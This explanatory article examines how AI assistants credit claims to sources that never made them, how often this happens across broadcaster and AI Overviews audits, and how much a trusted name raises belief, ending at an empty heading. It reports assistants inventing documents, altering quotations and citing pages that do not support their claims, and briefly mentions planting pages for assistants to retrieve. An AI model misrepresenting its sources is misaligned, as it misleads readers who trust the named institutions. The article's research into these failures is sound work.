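# How false source attributions in AI answers affect what people believe

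## What counts as a false attribution in an AI answer, and how could it persuade?

A false attribution credits a claim to a person or institution that did not make it. AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude sometimes produce false attributions when answering ordinary questions, often with a link beside the claim. Social psychologists have known since the mid-twentieth century that the name on a text can change how readers respond to it, so a false attribution may well make a claim more persuasive. How much more depends on what is false and which of the reader's reactions is measured.

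In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes asking Claude in April 2026 to summarise a paper he had written with Kirsten Jack in 2018. Claude wrote that the paper proved poetry boosts memory by 27%. The paper is a qualitative study of poems about environmental change by members of two community groups, in Manchester and Bristol. It did not look at memory and does not contain the 27% figure. Illingworth caught the error only because the paper was his, and he remarks that a precise number makes a sentence feel checked. He also reports that invented references have since almost disappeared from his own use of these tools. He now finds overclaiming instead, where the source is real but the summary goes further than the source does, for instance by turning a correlation into a cause.

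False attributions can enter an AI answer at several points. When an assistant has web search, its software turns the user's question into search queries, fetches some pages and places passages from them in the language model's input. The model then generates the reply a word or so at a time. It adds citations (links or numbered references) as it writes, or a later step adds them by matching finished sentences to pages. Unless the developer adds a check, the answer can cite a page that doesn't support the sentence beside the citation. Without search, the model has only the patterns it learned in training, and it produces plausible titles of non-existent works by the same process as real titles.

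### Five kinds of false attribution

The best catalogue of faults in AI answers comes from public broadcasters. In June and July 2025, staff at 22 of them evaluated more than 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to news questions. *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (Yezza, Fletcher and Verckist, 2025), a companion to that study from the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, sorts the faults into 38 types. Many of these, such as omissions or an over-confident tone, don't involve attribution. Those that do can be grouped into five kinds.

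| Kind | What goes wrong | Example from the broadcasters' evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Invented document | The cited page does not exist | Gemini supplied links to articles by the Norwegian broadcaster NRK that do not exist |
| Missing claim | The document exists but does not contain or support the claim | Perplexity cited the German news site Tagesschau as describing Viktor Orbán's rule as authoritarian; the cited page has no such description |
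| Altered quotation | The words in quotation marks differ from the speaker's | ChatGPT quoted Justin Trudeau on a "stupid trade war"; his words were "It's a very stupid thing to do" |
| Wrong institution | The answer credits the outlet that republished the material, not the one that produced it | Perplexity credited the Belgian broadcaster RTBF with reports that came almost entirely from news agencies |
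| Reported view as own view | The institution reported someone's opinion, and the answer presents it as the institution's | Copilot credited the German broadcaster ZDF with an analysis of climate change and fire risk; the claim came from Clair Barnes, a researcher at Imperial College London |

Illingworth's memory figure is an example of a missing claim, as is most overclaiming. Quotations that a model makes up belong in the same category as altered ones. Perplexity made up two, which it attributed to the Unite union and Birmingham City Council, in an answer about a strike by refuse workers. The categories can also overlap. In an answer about the Los Angeles fires, Gemini repeatedly credited statements to CBC News, the Canadian broadcaster, without linking to any CBC page, and CBC's evaluators could find the statements only in interviews with experts.

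An attribution can be false even if the claim is true. Barnes may be right about fire risk, in which case Copilot's readers learned something true but credited to the wrong source. In another answer, Copilot said NATO had 30 members and accurately cited a 2023 CBC story, but the story was out of date. That error falls outside the definition because the claim was false but the attribution was correct.

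The five kinds of false attribution are not equally serious. A reader who credits RTBF with a news agency's work loses little, since both are professional news organisations. Gemini made a more serious error when it listed the Swedish broadcaster SVT among Orbán's "critics", because SVT had only reported the criticism. The answer made one side of a political argument appear to have the support of a broadcaster that readers may consider impartial.

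These cases are errors, which can happen without anyone intending to mislead readers. Deception requires someone who intends the false belief, such as a campaigner who instructs a model to put a health agency's name on an invented statistic, or who plants pages for assistants to retrieve. If a reader cannot tell an error from a deception, there is no obvious reason why one should persuade more than the other. Their effects across a population may differ a good deal, because errors need not all favor the same conclusion and some of their effects can cancel, whereas a deceiver consistently promotes one conclusion and chooses the most persuasive source name.

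### Trust, belief, attitude and behaviour

Suppose an AI answer falsely attributes to the national statistics office a finding that rent control cut the building of new homes by a tenth. A reader might trust the answer more, rating it as more reliable because of the office's name. She might also come to believe the claim that rent control reduces building. Her attitude might change, turning her against rent control. *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) defines an attitude as a general evaluation of a person, object or issue. Finally, her behaviour might change if she votes differently.

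One of these four can easily change without the others, though people often treat them as the same. A reader can accept the claim about building and still favour rent control because she cares more about sitting tenants. Or she can turn against rent control and never vote on it. Petty (2020), in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model*, lists attitudes as only one influence on behaviour, alongside norms, habits and skills. So evidence that a citation makes an answer look trustworthy doesn't establish that it changes policy views, still less votes.

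Hovland and Weiss (1951) found this kind of separation in a classic experiment, *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*. They gave Yale students short articles on four topics and varied the name at the end of each. The article on whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine was attributed to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer in some booklets and to *Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper, in others. They had prepared the articles so that either source could plausibly have written them, which makes this an experiment on false attributions, though they didn't describe it that way.

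The names made no difference to what the students learned. They answered an average of 3.36 of four factual questions correctly when an article carried a trusted name and 3.26 when it carried a distrusted one. But the names did affect how students judged the articles. Among students who had not already agreed with an article's conclusion, 50% thought the facts justified it when the name was trusted, compared with 36.7% when it was distrusted. After subtracting shifts in the opposite direction, students' opinions moved towards the article's position in 23.0% of cases with trusted names and 6.6% with distrusted ones.

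In that study, however, "opinion" covers both beliefs and attitudes. The gap between the two names was 36 percentage points on the submarine, a question of fact, and about 9 on whether chemists should keep selling antihistamines without a prescription, a question of policy. Each figure is based on about thirty students, so this is at most a hint, but it fits the suspicion that a name changes beliefs more readily than it changes policy views.

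### Two ways a name can persuade

A source cue is any sign of who stands behind a claim, such as a logo, a link or the words "according to". As Crano and Riffat summarise in *The Demise of Trust*, Carl Hovland's group at Yale traced the power of these cues to two perceptions: expertise, the audience's sense that the source can produce valid information, and trustworthiness, the sense that it means to inform rather than persuade for its own gain. People would normally rate a national statistics office highly on both. How readers use these perceptions is more disputed.

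On one account, readers use a source's name as a shortcut for judging a claim. Petty and Cacioppo hold that people vary in how willing or able they are to think about a message. When they think hard, they judge it by its arguments, and otherwise they rely on something simple, such as the presence of an expert. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, made a similar distinction and described the sort of rule a reader might apply, that one can usually believe what experts state. Using the rule takes less effort but leads to more mistakes.

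Chaiken's own experiments varied how likeable the speaker was, not how expert. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) tested expertise more directly in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*. They played 145 undergraduates a speech in favour of compulsory final examinations. Half the students were told that the speech was based on a report by the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, led by a Princeton professor, and half that it was based on a report by a local high school class. The researchers also told some students that the change might come the following year and others that it would not come for ten years, when they would have left. The source made a significant difference only among students whom the examinations would not affect. Students who might have to take them were persuaded mainly by the quality of the arguments. If AI answers work the same way,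 a false attribution should be most persuasive when someone asks a question out of idle curiosity and reads the reply quickly.

The shortcut account also implies that the effect should fade, since Petty and Cacioppo expect attitudes based on cues to last less well than those based on arguments. The Yale results are consistent with this. Four weeks after reading, net opinion change towards the articles' positions had fallen from 23.0% to about 12% of cases under trusted names and risen from 6.6% to about 14% under distrusted ones, so the trusted names no longer had an advantage. Hovland and Weiss suggested that the students no longer spontaneously connected the articles with their supposed writers. Only 61 students completed all three questionnaires, so the exact figures should be given little weight.

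The rival account treats the name as evidence. Few readers can rerun a statistics office's survey, but if the office is usually right, they have good reason to believe what it publishes. Suppose a reader thinks a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and judges the office nine times as likely to publish it if it is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, she should be 90% confident in the claim after learning that the office published it. But from an AI answer, she learns only that the office reportedly published it. If she thinks one in five such attributions is false, and that a false one carries no information about whether the claim is true, her confidence should be 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50%, or 82%.

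*The appeal to expert opinion* (Harris, Hahn and colleagues, 2016) presents a fuller model of this type, with expertise and trustworthiness as separate inputs. In two experiments, people's ratings of how convincing an expert's backing made a claim broadly matched the model. *Argument Content and Argument Source* (Hahn, Harris and Corner, 2009) reports that the strength of an argument and the reliability of its source multiply in people's judgements. Naming a reliable source therefore adds more to a strong argument than to a weak one, which we would not expect if people relied on the name instead of scrutinising the argument.

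Kruglanski and Thompson (1999), in *Persuasion by a Single Route*, go further and deny that there are two processes. In their view, people treat both sources and arguments as evidence for a conclusion. They cite an experiment in which participants with a strong preference for certainty gave *more* weight to expertise when the topic mattered to them. The examination study does not refute their view either, because a student who treated the Carnegie name as one piece of evidence might well rely on it less once she had reason to listen to eight developed arguments.

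Both accounts probably describe some readers some of the time, and Petty and Cacioppo themselves allow that a source can serve as an argument. A reader who uses the name as a shortcut would be safer if she paid more attention, but attention alone won't protect a reader who treats the name as evidence, because she is right to give weight to the statistics office and has been given false information about what it published. Even a careful stranger could not have spotted a flaw in Illingworth's summary without opening the paper.

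### Measuring the effect

Researchers use randomised experiments to measure how much naming a source adds to an answer's persuasiveness. For example, 1,000 people might read the same AI answer about rent control, with a coin toss deciding whether each person's copy includes the words "according to the national statistics office". The control group's copies omit those words. Because assignment is random, the two groups should be alike on average in politics, education and everything else, so any difference in belief beyond what chance would produce, called the cue effect, comes from the added words.

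Suppose belief in the claim averages 50 on a 100-point scale in the control group and 55 in the group that saw the office's name. Whether five points is a large difference depends on how much people's responses vary and on the scale, which differs between studies. Researchers therefore divide the difference by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how far individual responses typically lie from the average. If the SD is 25 points, the cue effect is 5 ÷ 25 = 0.2 SD. If responses follow the usual bell curve, the average person who saw the office's name would then believe the claim more strongly than about 58% of the control group.

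Petty and colleagues reported their results in nearly this form. Attitudes averaged 0.21 when the speech was attributed to the Carnegie Commission and −0.21 when it was attributed to the school class, a gap of a little over 0.4 SD. That gap compares an impressive source with an unimpressive one, so it doesn't show how much a trusted name adds. Some of it may come from students discounting the speech because schoolchildren had supposedly prepared it. The researchers added a control group about two years later, but its 18 members heard no speech. Hovland and Weiss had noted the same limitation in their own design in 1951 and called for a neutral baseline. For a false attribution in an AI answer, that baseline is the same claim in the same words with no source named.

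## How often do AI answers attribute claims to the wrong source?

Published estimates of how often AI answers go beyond their sources range from about 5% to more than half. Most of that spread comes from whether auditors counted single statements or whole answers, contradictions or any imperfect match, and wrong links or missing ones. Hardly any auditors set out to count false attributions, so estimating their rate means working back from broader figures, which is easier with some idea of how the error arises.

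### How the wrong name gets attached

Some false attributions start when a chatbot's search finds the wrong page. *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), examines 12,600 answers that six chatbots gave to questions about same-day BBC News stories. In about a third of the 1,497 wrong answers, the chatbot had answered from a page on the right subject that contained different facts. One question concerned India's share of the world's merchant sailors, which BBC Hindi had put at 7%. The chatbot found an English-language industry site that gave 10–12%, and answered 10%. If a user had asked what the BBC reported, that answer would have falsely attributed the 10% figure to the BBC.

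A sentence can also combine information from several pages but link to only one, which makes that page look like the source for all of it. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the full report on the broadcasters' mid-2025 evaluation, describes a case in which Copilot mixed up Elon Musk's resignation as an adviser to Donald Trump with the row over whether he had given a Nazi salute. The answer made it seem that the row had caused the resignation. Copilot credited this to the German broadcaster ZDF, but the ZDF page it cited was a photo gallery. The misquotation of Justin Trudeau probably has a similar origin, since Radio-Canada's evaluator pointed out that several outlets had paraphrased him as denouncing a "stupid" trade war.

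Other claims come from the model's training data, and the model adds a link afterwards. In late May 2025, ChatGPT told the Finnish broadcaster Yle that Pope Francis led the Catholic Church. Francis had died in April, so the claim very likely came from training data. One of the links ChatGPT supplied went to the Wikipedia entry about Yle.

In *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026), van Dort and Heuss studied what makes Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from 2024, cite a document. They ran it twice on each question, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant document. Then they copied internal values from one run into the other and measured whether the model became more or less likely to open a citation bracket. When the question was about Uganda's capital and the document said "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", copying the values at the word "Uganda" in the question was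 enough to switch the citation on or off, although the question was worded the same in both runs. The values at the answer word, "Kampala", mattered less than the researchers had expected. The model seems to cite largely because the question and the document mention the same name, which may help explain how a model can cite a page it did not use.

If commercial assistants work the same way, which this experiment cannot establish, they will tend to cite pages on the right subject for claims those pages do not contain. Van Dort and Heuss therefore distinguish a correct citation, where the page supports the claim, from a faithful one, where the model used the page to produce the claim. A citation that is correct but unfaithful does not mislead readers, but it is correct by luck, and the next one may not be. Software that matches finished sentences to pages has much the same weakness, since similar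 wording does not guarantee the same claim.

The last two causes are finding only a republished copy of an article and, when summarizing, naming only the outlet and not the person it quoted. Gemini, for example, credited the Belgian broadcaster VRT with the view that the AI revolution would not have happened without Nvidia, which was the opinion of Tom Simonts, a financial economist. In a stranger case, Perplexity found nothing about Musk's salute on the Georgian broadcaster's site, 1tv.ge, and concluded that "according to 1tv.ge" he had not given one.

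### What the broadcasters counted

The EBU report is the largest audit of AI news answers by human judges. Twenty-two broadcasters took part, working in 18 countries and 14 languages. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, they asked the free versions of four assistants 30 shared questions, such as "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Some broadcasters added local questions, but the headline figures come from the 2,709 answers to the shared ones. Journalists from the broadcasters rated each answer without knowing which assistant had produced it. They called a problem significant if it could materially affect the reader's understanding or ability to check the answer.

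By that standard, 45% of answers had at least one significant problem and 31% had a significant sourcing problem. People often cite the 31% figure when discussing false attribution, but it considerably overstates how common that error is. It includes answers with no link to a specific page, which is not in itself a false attribution. It also includes attributions such as "according to RTVE and other sources" with no link to RTVE, the Spanish broadcaster. Some of these attributions were false, but the evaluators could not check others.

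Separating the parts changes the comparison between assistants.

| Assistant | Significant problem of any kind | Significant sourcing problem | Incorrect or uncheckable claims about sources | Significant factual error in material credited to the broadcaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | at most 4% | 9% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | at most 4% | 11% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 54% | 10% |
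| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | at most 4% | 12% |

The last column shows the raw counts in the report's appendix divided by each assistant's total number of answers. Gemini looks three to five times as bad as its rivals on sourcing as a whole, but it gets the broadcaster's own material wrong about as often as they do. Its distinctive fault was naming a broadcaster without a matching link, and 42% of its answers had no direct link to any source.

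The EBU gives less prominence to the figure that comes closest to measuring false attribution. Of the answers that referred to the evaluating broadcaster's content, 15% misrepresented it through a significant factual error or a bad quotation. That is about 12% of all answers, since 2,221 of the 2,709 referred to that content. The EBU also counted 141 answers, or 5% of the total, in which the assistant added a value judgement that readers could take for the broadcaster's. For example, ChatGPT cited RTBF for the statement that Trump used "simplistic, even flawed" methods to set tariffs, but RTBF had used neither word.

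Of the 1,053 answers that contained quotations, 12% had significant errors in the quoted words or the speaker, ranging from 4% for Copilot to 20% for Gemini. Answers with these errors made up 5% of all answers. In the BBC's first study, published in February 2025, 13% of the quotations credited to BBC articles differed from the original or did not appear in the cited article. The 12% and 13% figures can't be used to judge whether misquotation became more or less common, because the 12% is a share of answers and the 13% is a share of quotations.

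A fairer comparison uses only the BBC's own ratings in both rounds. The share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% of the 362 generated in December 2024 to 37% of the 237 generated six months later. The share with significant sourcing problems fell from 27% to 10% for Copilot but stayed at about 47% for Gemini. The first round used paid versions of some assistants and the second used free ones, so better subscriptions probably don't explain the improvement.

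All these numbers call for some caution because the broadcasters want AI companies and regulators to act on the results, and their own staff did the judging. Project teams checked the evidence for every significant problem, which should have removed many false alarms but would not have found errors the journalists missed. Some broadcasters may still have judged more strictly than others, since the rate of significant sourcing problems ranged from 14% at one to 51% at another with the same shared questions.

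The questions came from real audience searches, and the organisers picked those that most of the broadcasters had covered, without regard to difficulty. They also had to settle the list well in advance, which excluded many breaking stories, and assistants handle breaking stories badly. Both choices probably improved the assistants' results, but the wording of the prompts probably worsened them. Each prompt began with an instruction such as "Use NPR sources where possible", which few ordinary users would type. The EBU suggests that Gemini's unlinked "according to" phrases may be an attempt to follow this instruction in wording only. If so, the instruction caused some of the errors the audit recorded, and Gemini's 54% is a poor guide to how often it names broadcasters unprompted.

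### Two narrower tests from 2025

In March 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University published a test that looked only at whether AI search tools could identify where a piece of text came from (*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, Columbia Journalism Review). The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave eight tools an excerpt from each article, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. Every excerpt was easy to trace with an ordinary Google search, which returned the original among its first three results.

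The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Error rates ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok-3. The tools made up links, cited copies of articles on other sites instead of the originals, and seldom declined to answer. The paid tools gave more confident wrong answers than the free ones. Licensing articles to an AI company did not guarantee that its chatbot would cite the publisher accurately.

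These error rates are not a good estimate for everyday answers. People rarely paste in a paragraph and ask who wrote it, and an assistant summarising a page it has just fetched has an easier task because it already has the page's address. The test is better evidence about the republished-copy problem and about how assistants perform when they must supply a source for existing text.

In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) tested chat assistants under conditions closer to normal use. They took 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked, on health, climate, the war in Ukraine, American politics and local matters. They phrased each claim in six ways, some sceptical and some credulous, and put it to ChatGPT (running GPT-4o and then GPT-5), Perplexity and Qwen Chat. A language model then split the answers into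 single factual statements and compared each with the cited pages. The pages supported 86% of the statements from Perplexity, 85% from GPT-5, 83% from GPT-4o and 74% from Qwen Chat.

So between one statement in seven and one in four lacked support. The checker may have wrongly marked some statements as unsupported, because it was given only the five most relevant passages of 500 characters and could have missed support elsewhere on a page. GPT-4o did worse in an earlier test by Wu and colleagues (2025), summarised in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026). Even with web search, its sources did not support about 30% of its statements.

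Vykopal and colleagues also rated the credibility of the cited sites and classed 71% to 86% of them as credible, depending on the assistant. Low-credibility sites made up at most 2.3%, and most of the rest were of middling or mixed reliability. So when an assistant overstates what a page contains, the page usually belongs to a reputable source, which makes the overstatement more persuasive to readers who rely on a source's reputation.

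### Have newer models improved?

The companies have since replaced most of the models in these tests. The EBU was still quoting the October 2025 figures in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), so it had apparently not published a new round by then. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact has begun asking leading chatbots the same questions every day. Its first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, covers 22 questions over ten weeks and describes reliable answers to many of them, but inconsistency in how openly the chatbots attributed claims. The project will be more useful for tracking change once more reports appear.

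*Measuring Google AI Overviews*, the largest audit from 2026, examined the summaries that Google places above its search results. The researchers ran 55,393 trending American searches in March and April and collected the 7,583 overviews that appeared. A language model broke these into 98,020 claims and compared each with the full text of every page the overview cited. It judged 11.0% of the claims inconsistent with their sources. No cited page mentioned 7.0% of the claims, a cited page contradicted 2.7%, and the cited pages disagreed about 1.4%. Human annotators agreed with 98 of 100 verdicts.

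Part of that 11% is an artefact of how the researchers collected sources. They did not collect posts or videos from social media, and some claims may have come from there. If all the unsupported claims in overviews that cited social media were in fact supported, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts also inflated the rate, because the cited pages had changed by the time the researchers saved them. But the check could also miss misattributions, because it accepted a claim if any cited page supported it, even if the link beside the claim led to a different page. For example, an overview that credited the BBC with a finding from Reuters would have passed if it also cited the Reuters page.

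A smaller test gives the only before-and-after comparison for the same product, Google's AI Overviews. The start-up Oumi ran 4,326 searches on behalf of *The New York Times*. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that accuracy rose from 85% with Gemini 2 to 91% with Gemini 3, but the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support also rose, from 37% to 56%. That means answers that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54% of the total to 40%.

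Google responded that the study has "serious holes". One fair complaint is that its questions were rather different from ordinary searches. *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) indicates that the questions came from SimpleQA, a published set of short factual questions with one right answer each. This weakens the absolute figures more than the comparison between the two models, since both faced the same kind of question.

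Oumi's 56% is a share of whole answers, while the larger audit's 11% is a share of individual claims. An overview contains about 13 claims on average. In the larger audit, only 42% of overviews had support for every claim, so 58% contained at least one unsupported claim, which is close to Oumi's figure.

The measured rate depends as much on how strictly support is judged as on the unit being checked. The larger audit found that cited pages supported 95% of claims in health overviews. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), on medical AI Overviews, found support for 47.1% of the statements that carried a direct citation, and found that 20.8% of all statements were facts with no citation. Both studies cover the same Google product in the same year. Some of the gap probably comes from comparing a statement with its own link instead of with every page in the list, and some from how lenient each checker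 was.

Specialist research tools show a similar pattern. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) used unsolved biomedical questions to test agents built on three Chinese open-weight models. Nearly all the papers they cited existed, though one model, GLM-5.1, made up some clinical-trial numbers. But one AI judge rated 15.9% of the 4,649 real citations as not supporting the claim, and a second judge rated 10.6% that way. The first judge rated only 37% as fully supporting the claim and another 47% as partly supporting it.

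Whether errors are becoming less common therefore depends on the type of error. Invented documents have become rarer, which fits Illingworth's experience, and answers are more often true. But there is no good evidence that real sources now support the claims beside them more often, and Oumi's result suggests they do so less often. Accuracy may have risen while support fell because better models answer more questions correctly from memory and then attach a page that covers only part of the answer, though this explanation is speculative. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), the paper behind the Stanford audit, found no significant link between how often a chatbot cited pages and how accurate it was.

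### A range for false attributions

The best guess is that about 10% of answers to news and factual questions from assistants with web search credit a named institution with something it did not say. A reasonable range is 5% to 20%. An answer counts if it contains at least one such error serious enough to mislead. The estimate is based on two rough calculations.

The first estimate uses the EBU's counts. About 12% of answers materially misrepresented the broadcaster they drew on, and 5% contained value judgements that readers could take for the broadcaster's. Together these make 17%, if no answer had both faults. The total excludes unlinked "according to" claims because the evaluators could not establish how many were false. It is probably inflated because the prompts included an instruction to use a particular broadcaster, and 82% of answers referred to that broadcaster. In the Stanford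 audit, where the prompts had no such instruction, the share of answers that cited the BBC ranged from none for Claude 4.5 Sonnet to 28.5% for Grok 4. On the other hand, the EBU's journalists recorded only misrepresentation of their own broadcaster, so the 12% would not include a false statement credited to the White House or a health agency.

The second calculation uses the 2026 figures for AI Overviews, where between 5.3% and 11% of claims lacked support. If each answer credits one statement to a named institution, and that statement lacks support as often as any other, then 5% to 11% of answers would contain a false attribution. If each answer contains two such statements, and whether one lacks support is independent of the other, the share would be between 10% (1 − 0.947²) and 21% (1 − 0.89²).

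The weak point is the number of attributed statements per answer, which is an assumption. None of these audits counted them, and the automated ones discarded attributions. The AI Overviews study used software instructed to extract facts about the world, not about the source, while Vykopal and colleagues set aside statements that report what others have claimed. If an answer stated that "according to the national statistics office, rents rose 8%", the AI Overviews method would have checked whether rents rose 8%, but not whether the statistics office had reported it.

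More than half of AI Overviews contain an unsupported claim, which could support a much higher figure if every link counted as a credit to the linked site. But many of those claims have no link of their own, and many concern sports fixtures or ticket sales, where no institution's authority is at stake. Individual assistants can still fall well outside the range. If at least half of the Gemini answers with incorrect or uncheckable sourcing claims in mid-2025 contained a false one, Gemini's rate in that test was at least 27%.

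## How much more do people believe a claim when a trusted institution's name is on it?

Putting a trusted institution's name on a claim makes people believe it a little more, by about 0.2 standard deviations in the experiment that most resembles a false attribution. The effect was larger in older experiments, partly because they compared a trusted name with a distrusted one instead of with no name. A name also adds little when readers already find the claim plausible, which is why studies of real news outlets often find that showing the publisher makes little difference.

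### The same article under a different name

In a 1951 Yale experiment by Hovland and Weiss, students read identical articles under trusted or distrusted names, and the articles changed more opinions when the name was trusted. The researchers had asked the students five days earlier how trustworthy they found each source, which confirmed that the names differed as intended. But the advantage of the trusted name varied considerably. Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel (2010) converted the results for each article into standard deviation units in *The Effects of Source Credibility*.

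| Question the article addressed | Trusted name (share of students who trusted it) | Distrusted name (share who trusted it) | Advantage of the trusted name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone build an atomic submarine yet? | Robert Oppenheimer (94%) | *Pravda* (1%) | 0.83 SD |
| Is the steel industry to blame for the steel shortage? | *Bulletin of National Resources Planning Board* (81%) | A right-wing newspaper columnist (17%) | 0.45 SD |
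| Should chemists keep selling antihistamines without a prescription? | *New England Journal of Biology and Medicine* (95%) | A mass-circulation picture magazine (6%) | 0.38 SD |
| Will television reduce the number of cinemas by 1955? | *Fortune* (89%) | A film-gossip columnist (21%) | 0.03 SD |

The article on cinemas persuaded students about equally under either name, although they trusted *Fortune* far more than the columnist. Perhaps they thought that someone who wrote about films for a living would know about cinemas, which their ratings would not have shown because the questionnaire covered only general trustworthiness. The result counts against the idea that a trusted name persuades people more on questions of fact than on questions of policy, because the number of cinemas in 1955 was a question of fact.

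Each article had so few readers that the ranking is unreliable. The 95% confidence interval for the submarine article runs from 0.29 to 1.36 SD. An average over many experiments is more reliable.

### What the pooled experiments measure

A meta-analysis by Kumkale and colleagues averaged the results of 53 comparisons, covering 4,502 people and including comparisons from the four Yale articles. Each one tested a credible source against a non-credible source and measured how far people came to agree with the message. Immediately after receiving the message, people agreed with it more when the source was credible, by an average of 0.42 SD, or 0.35 SD under a method that gives large studies more weight.

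Like the gap in the examination study, these figures include any discounting of the weaker source. If discounting accounts for half of the advantage, the trusted name adds about 0.2 SD. About a quarter of the studies included a group that read the message with no source named, but Kumkale and colleagues used those groups to compare how quickly opinions faded, not to work out how much each source contributed to the initial gap. They also excluded studies in which participants didn't see the intended weak source as weaker. That is reasonable for studying what credibility does, but in everyday reading many source cues make no impression.

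Ou and Ho (2024), in *Factors Associated with Information Credibility Perceptions*, pooled 85 studies of how credible people found a message, an outcome closer to belief than to attitude.

A meta-analysis of 14 studies found a correlation of 0.42 between the credibility of a source and the credibility of its message, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. But half of the studies were surveys, in which the same people typically rate both the source and the message. A person who already agrees with a message may rate its source more highly for that reason. In the seven experiments, the correlation was only 0.26, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.54 standard deviations between two groups of equal size. For expertise alone, the correlation in experiments was 0.13, or about 0.26 standard deviations.

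Even by the lower experimental figure for credibility, the source mattered about as much as the quality of the message's arguments. Argument quality had a correlation of 0.23 with perceived credibility in experiments.

Experiments on social media posts come closer to the comparison that matters for false attributions, because their control groups are meant to see the same post without the cue being tested. Across 18 such experiments with 14,188 participants, adding a cue raised perceived credibility by an average of 0.31 SD. Cues about who stood behind the post, such as an expert or official account, raised it by about 0.41 SD, while cues about other users' reactions, such as likes, raised it by about 0.19 SD. Effects were about twice as large among students as among other adults, and smaller in more recent experiments, so the effect of a source cue on the general public today is probably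 below 0.41 SD.

None of these averages is limited to cases where the institution never made the claim. In some of the pooled experiments, the researchers invented the attribution, as Hovland and Weiss did, but they seldom tested whether a false attribution raises belief in a false claim as much as in a true one.

### False news with a BBC logo

In *Credibility as a Double-Edged Sword*, Vaccari, Chadwick and colleagues (2025) measured how attributing news to the BBC affected whether people believed it. In May and June 2023, they showed 2,580 British WhatsApp users a mock-up of a chat in which a relative, friend or acquaintance had forwarded some news. The sample matched the adult population on age, gender, education, ethnicity and region. Each participant saw one true or false message about climate change or the new law requiring voters to show identification. A randomly chosen half saw the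 message with a BBC News logo, the BBC's web address and a link, while the other half saw it with no source.

The researchers took the false claims from posts circulating at the time and the true ones from fact-checks that had debunked those posts. The false climate message claimed that the Sun's natural cycle would cool the Earth by 2°C this century, and the true version put the cooling at 0.1 to 0.2°C. The link looked like a BBC address but led to no real page, so even the true messages credited the BBC with an article it had not published.

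Participants had to look at the message for at least 30 seconds. They then rated its accuracy from 0 ("definitely false") to 4 ("definitely true"), with 2 meaning they were not sure. They also rated, on similar scales, how likely they were to respond in various ways.

| Average response, 0–4 | False, no source | False, BBC News | True, no source | True, BBC News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message is accurate | 1.65 | 1.89 | 1.84 | 2.01 |
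| Would share it | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Would stay silent | 2.08 | 2.23 | 2.17 | 2.32 |
| Would ask the sender for more information | 1.78 | 1.61 | 1.79 | 1.49 |
| Would reply with more information | 1.48 | 1.45 | 1.46 | 1.37 |
| Would check it online | 2.27 | 2.23 | 2.35 | 2.26 |

The BBC's name raised the rated accuracy of false messages by 0.24 points, or about 0.21 SD. For true messages the gain was 0.17 points, or 0.15 SD. Vaccari and colleagues had predicted that the name would raise ratings of false messages more, because those ratings start lower, but the difference between the two gains could easily be due to chance. For true and false messages together, the averages differ by 0.21 points, although the article's text gives 0.25, which does not match its table.

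Without a source, readers on average rated false messages between "probably false" and "not sure". With the BBC's name, the average was close to "not sure", so a gain of 0.21 SD did not turn disbelief into belief.

The researchers give most weight to another result, that people responded to false messages with the BBC's name in a way that was "statistically indistinguishable" from their response to true ones. The evidence for this is much stronger when the true messages had no source. False messages with the BBC's name scored 1.89 and true messages with no source scored 1.84, a trivial difference. True messages with the BBC's name scored 2.01. The researchers treat the gap between 1.89 and 2.01 as no difference because the two confidence intervals overlap, but intervals can overlap even when a direct test would find a difference. A rough test based on the published intervals gives a p-value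 of about 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

In the study, a false message with the BBC's name was about as believable as a true message without it. Discernment, the difference between how much people believe true claims and false ones, was 0.19 points without a source and 0.13 with the BBC's name. These two figures were not statistically distinguishable, so the study does not show that the BBC's name reduced discernment.

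This result partly reflects how hard it was to tell the true messages from the false ones. Few people can judge whether the Sun will cool the Earth by two degrees or by a fifth of a degree. Without a source, true messages scored only 0.19 points higher than false ones, so a modest boost was enough to close the gap. If the false messages had been easier to recognise, the same boost would have left them well behind.

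#### Sharing and checking

The effects on behaviour were less consistent. People who saw the BBC's name were less likely to say they would ask the sender for more information, by about a fifth of a standard deviation, and more likely to say they would stay silent. They were also slightly more inclined to share the message, but this result (p = 0.025) missed the threshold of 0.003 that the researchers set to account for 18 comparisons. Nearly everyone was reluctant to share, with average ratings below 1 ("probably not").

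The name seems to have discouraged people from questioning the sender, but it had no detectable effect on whether they said they would check the message online (p = 0.195). They were answering about an imaginary chat, so real behaviour may differ. Questioning the sender may also feel more confrontational than searching privately. If the same is true of people who use AI assistants, a familiar name might reduce follow-up questions, though people have less reason to worry about offending a chatbot than a friend.

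#### How far the result extends

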